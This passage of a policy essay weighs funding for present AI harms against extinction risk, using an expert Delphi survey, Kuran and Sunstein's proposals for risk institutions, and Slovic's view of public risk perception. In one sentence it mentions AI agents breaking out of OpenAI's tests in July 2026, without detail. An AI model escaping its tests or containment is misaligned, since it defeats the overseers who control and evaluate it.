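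The next dollar also does less once the best projects are funded. Because AI safety funding has grown recently, another $10 million may achieve less than it would have in 2020, unless the field now has many more good researchers to spend it. Returns can fall for work on present harms too. The first independent audit of a popular hiring program might uncover a flaw that affects thousands of applicants, but the twentieth probably won't.

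Millum argues that a disease is underfunded if its share of research money is smaller than its share of the global burden, given the scientific opportunities. By that standard, a harm may deserve more or less than its share of the burden, depending on how well people know how to reduce it. Millum and colleagues found near-universal agreement that health research should both improve health and distribute the benefits fairly, but almost no discussion of how to trade one off against the other. Many present AI harms fall on people who are already disadvantaged, so a funder who cares about fairness could reasonably favor work on those harms even if their total burden were smaller.

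### What 272 experts feared

When good measurements are lacking, researchers often ask experts. Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with people from 37 countries. The experts rated the severity of a risk only if they knew the subject, but all could name up to three top concerns from the full list of 24 risks.

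| Risk | Experts naming it a top concern | Average severity, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% | 3.49 |
| Power centralization | 23.5% | 3.47 |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% | Not in the top five |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% | Not in the top five |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% | 3.49 |
| Competitive dynamics | Not in the top five | 3.49 |
| False information | Not in the top five | 3.44 |

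The concerns were widely spread. Just over a quarter of the experts picked the most popular risk, only about twice the roughly 12.5 percent expected if everyone had picked three risks at random.

The two rankings also differed, with overreliance on AI eighth among the top concerns but twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside an expert's own field may have been more salient, or that the experts cared about something the severity scale missed. If the first explanation is right, experts on AI risk are open to the same influences as everyone else. The severity ranking is no better a basis for setting a budget, because only 0.05 points separate its top five risks.

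The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as before. Catastrophic outcomes here include losses of more than $100 billion as well as mass death. With practical safeguards, five risks stayed above 10 percent. They included environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment, which campaigners on present harms would claim as their subjects. The panel's worries therefore don't divide neatly between the two camps.

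The probabilities may well be too high. Even with safeguards, the panel gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5 percent chance of catastrophe. That included exposure to toxic content, although one expert wrote that toxic content alone was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The experts had to divide 100 points among five levels of severity, which may have tempted them to put a few on the most severe level. People who volunteer for a survey like this may also be more worried than their colleagues. But the panel finished before AI agents broke out of OpenAI's tests in July 2026, and some members might give higher numbers now.

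The study ranks dangers but does not compare ways to spend money on them. With safeguards, the estimated chance that dangerous capabilities cause a catastrophe falls from about 22 to 12 percent. Saeri and colleagues point out that risks that start higher have more room to fall, so this drop may not mean that spending on safeguards works well. They did not ask which measures would work or what those measures would cost.

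### Protecting priorities from alarm

If measurement can't settle whether present harms get too little, someone has to decide. Kuran and Sunstein want institutions that can resist a sudden public scare. They cite an estimate that the American government could save another 60,000 lives a year without spending more by setting better priorities. They propose a congressional committee that would compare risks of every kind and have a say over budgets. Outside scientists would review the evidence behind new rules, and a public website would list the probability of each danger, with an explanation of where experts disagree.

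They also favor cost-benefit analysis as a check, but not as the only test. In one of their examples, officials considered requiring young children to fly in their own safety seats. An analysis showed that the rule would lead to more deaths because more families would drive instead, and this helped defeat it.

On AI, such a committee would have to consider voice-cloning fraud, hiring software and extinction together, instead of holding hearings on whichever was in the news. When Jacob Coxon's resignation alarmed the public in September 2026, it could have asked reviewers to examine the reasons for estimating a 10 percent chance of extinction before anyone drafted a bill. The website could have shown that estimate beside much lower ones. Kuran and Sunstein also want officials to act on serious dangers that the public overlooks, which could help people rejected by biased software who have no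 movement campaigning for them.

But reviewers can't test for extinction risk the way they could have tested the soil at Love Canal. Kuran and Sunstein concede that scientists have biases too, and that where prediction is hard, experts with models can be more overconfident than ordinary people who realize how little they know. That description fits AI forecasting. Many of the best-informed people also work for the companies whose products the committee would judge.

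The main objection is that such institutions would take decisions about values away from the public. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues raised it in *Fear of Democracy* (2006), a review of a later book in which Sunstein again wanted to give more power to insulated experts. They argued that people's fears reflect their ideas of a good society, and that expert cost-benefit analysis "systematically detaches law from popular understandings of the ideal society."

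### The public's broader sense of risk

Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, argued in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* (1999) that danger is real but risk is socially constructed. In his view, every risk assessment mixes science with judgment, so experts can't claim that they supply the facts and the public only emotion. In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* (Kahan and Slovic, 2006), he and the law professor Dan Kahan wrote that anyone genuinely committed to democracy must not simply dismiss the public's views as errors of reasoning.

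Kuran and Sunstein accept part of this. They agree, for example, that a government could regulate coal-fired power plants before bicycles even if regulating bicycles would save more lives. AI has several of the features that they say make a risk less acceptable to the public, though some of the entries below are debatable.

| Feature | Extinction | Biased hiring software | Voice-cloning fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
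| Victims did not choose the risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Threatens future generations | Yes | Indirectly | No |
| Irreversible | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Falls unfairly on some groups | No | Yes | Partly |
| Has victims we can identify | No | Rarely | Yes |
| Does harm now | No | Yes | Yes |

The public's broader sense of risk therefore favors neither cause, but it includes considerations that a count of deaths or dollars leaves out. When software rejects a job applicant because of her race, she suffers an insult as well as a loss of wages. People may also refuse to let a few companies risk everyone's lives, even if the chance of disaster is only one in 1,000. In Slovic's view, a government should take both objections seriously without first converting them into expected deaths.

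The main objection to this view is that a cascade may have produced the public's priorities. Kuran and Sunstein warn that an apparently richer way of thinking often rests on distorted information. In *Misfearing*, Sunstein (2006) replied to his critics that cultural differences in what people fear come largely from the same limits on reasoning, including the influence of other people. The recent rise in American liberals' fear that AI will end humanity may be an example, since their basic values probably did not change so much in three years. Kahan and Slovic could answer that liberals' values stayed the same but AI came to stand for something new, such as the power of technology companies.

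### Experts score, the public weighs

Some health researchers have experts score each proposal on several criteria and let people from the wider community decide how much each criterion should count. Millum and colleagues describe this method, which was originally designed for research on child health. An invented example shows how it could work for two AI programs, with scores out of 100.

| | Tests for dangerous capabilities | Audits of hiring software |
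|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 40 | 80 |
| Harm prevented if it succeeds | 90 | 40 |
| Fairness | 30 | 80 |
| Average, all criteria equal | 53 | 67 |
| Average, harm prevented counts triple | 68 | 56 |

The audits rank first if the public weighs the criteria equally, but the tests do if it cares most about how much harm each option prevents. Neither group could attribute its part of the decision to the other.

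The method would not remove the disagreement about extinction, because the score of 90 depends on a probability that the experts dispute. The organizers could publish a separate ranking for each of several probabilities, which would at least show whether the dispute changes the result. They would also have to decide whom to invite. The James Lind Alliance, which brings British patients, carers and clinicians together to choose research questions, excludes drug companies. A similar rule for AI companies would prevent a conflict of interest, but it would exclude some of the people who know most about the systems.

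Funders might then ignore the result. Researchers for the alliance interviewed 22 British funding organizations, and none made a proposal's fit with research priorities a major or explicit part of its decisions.
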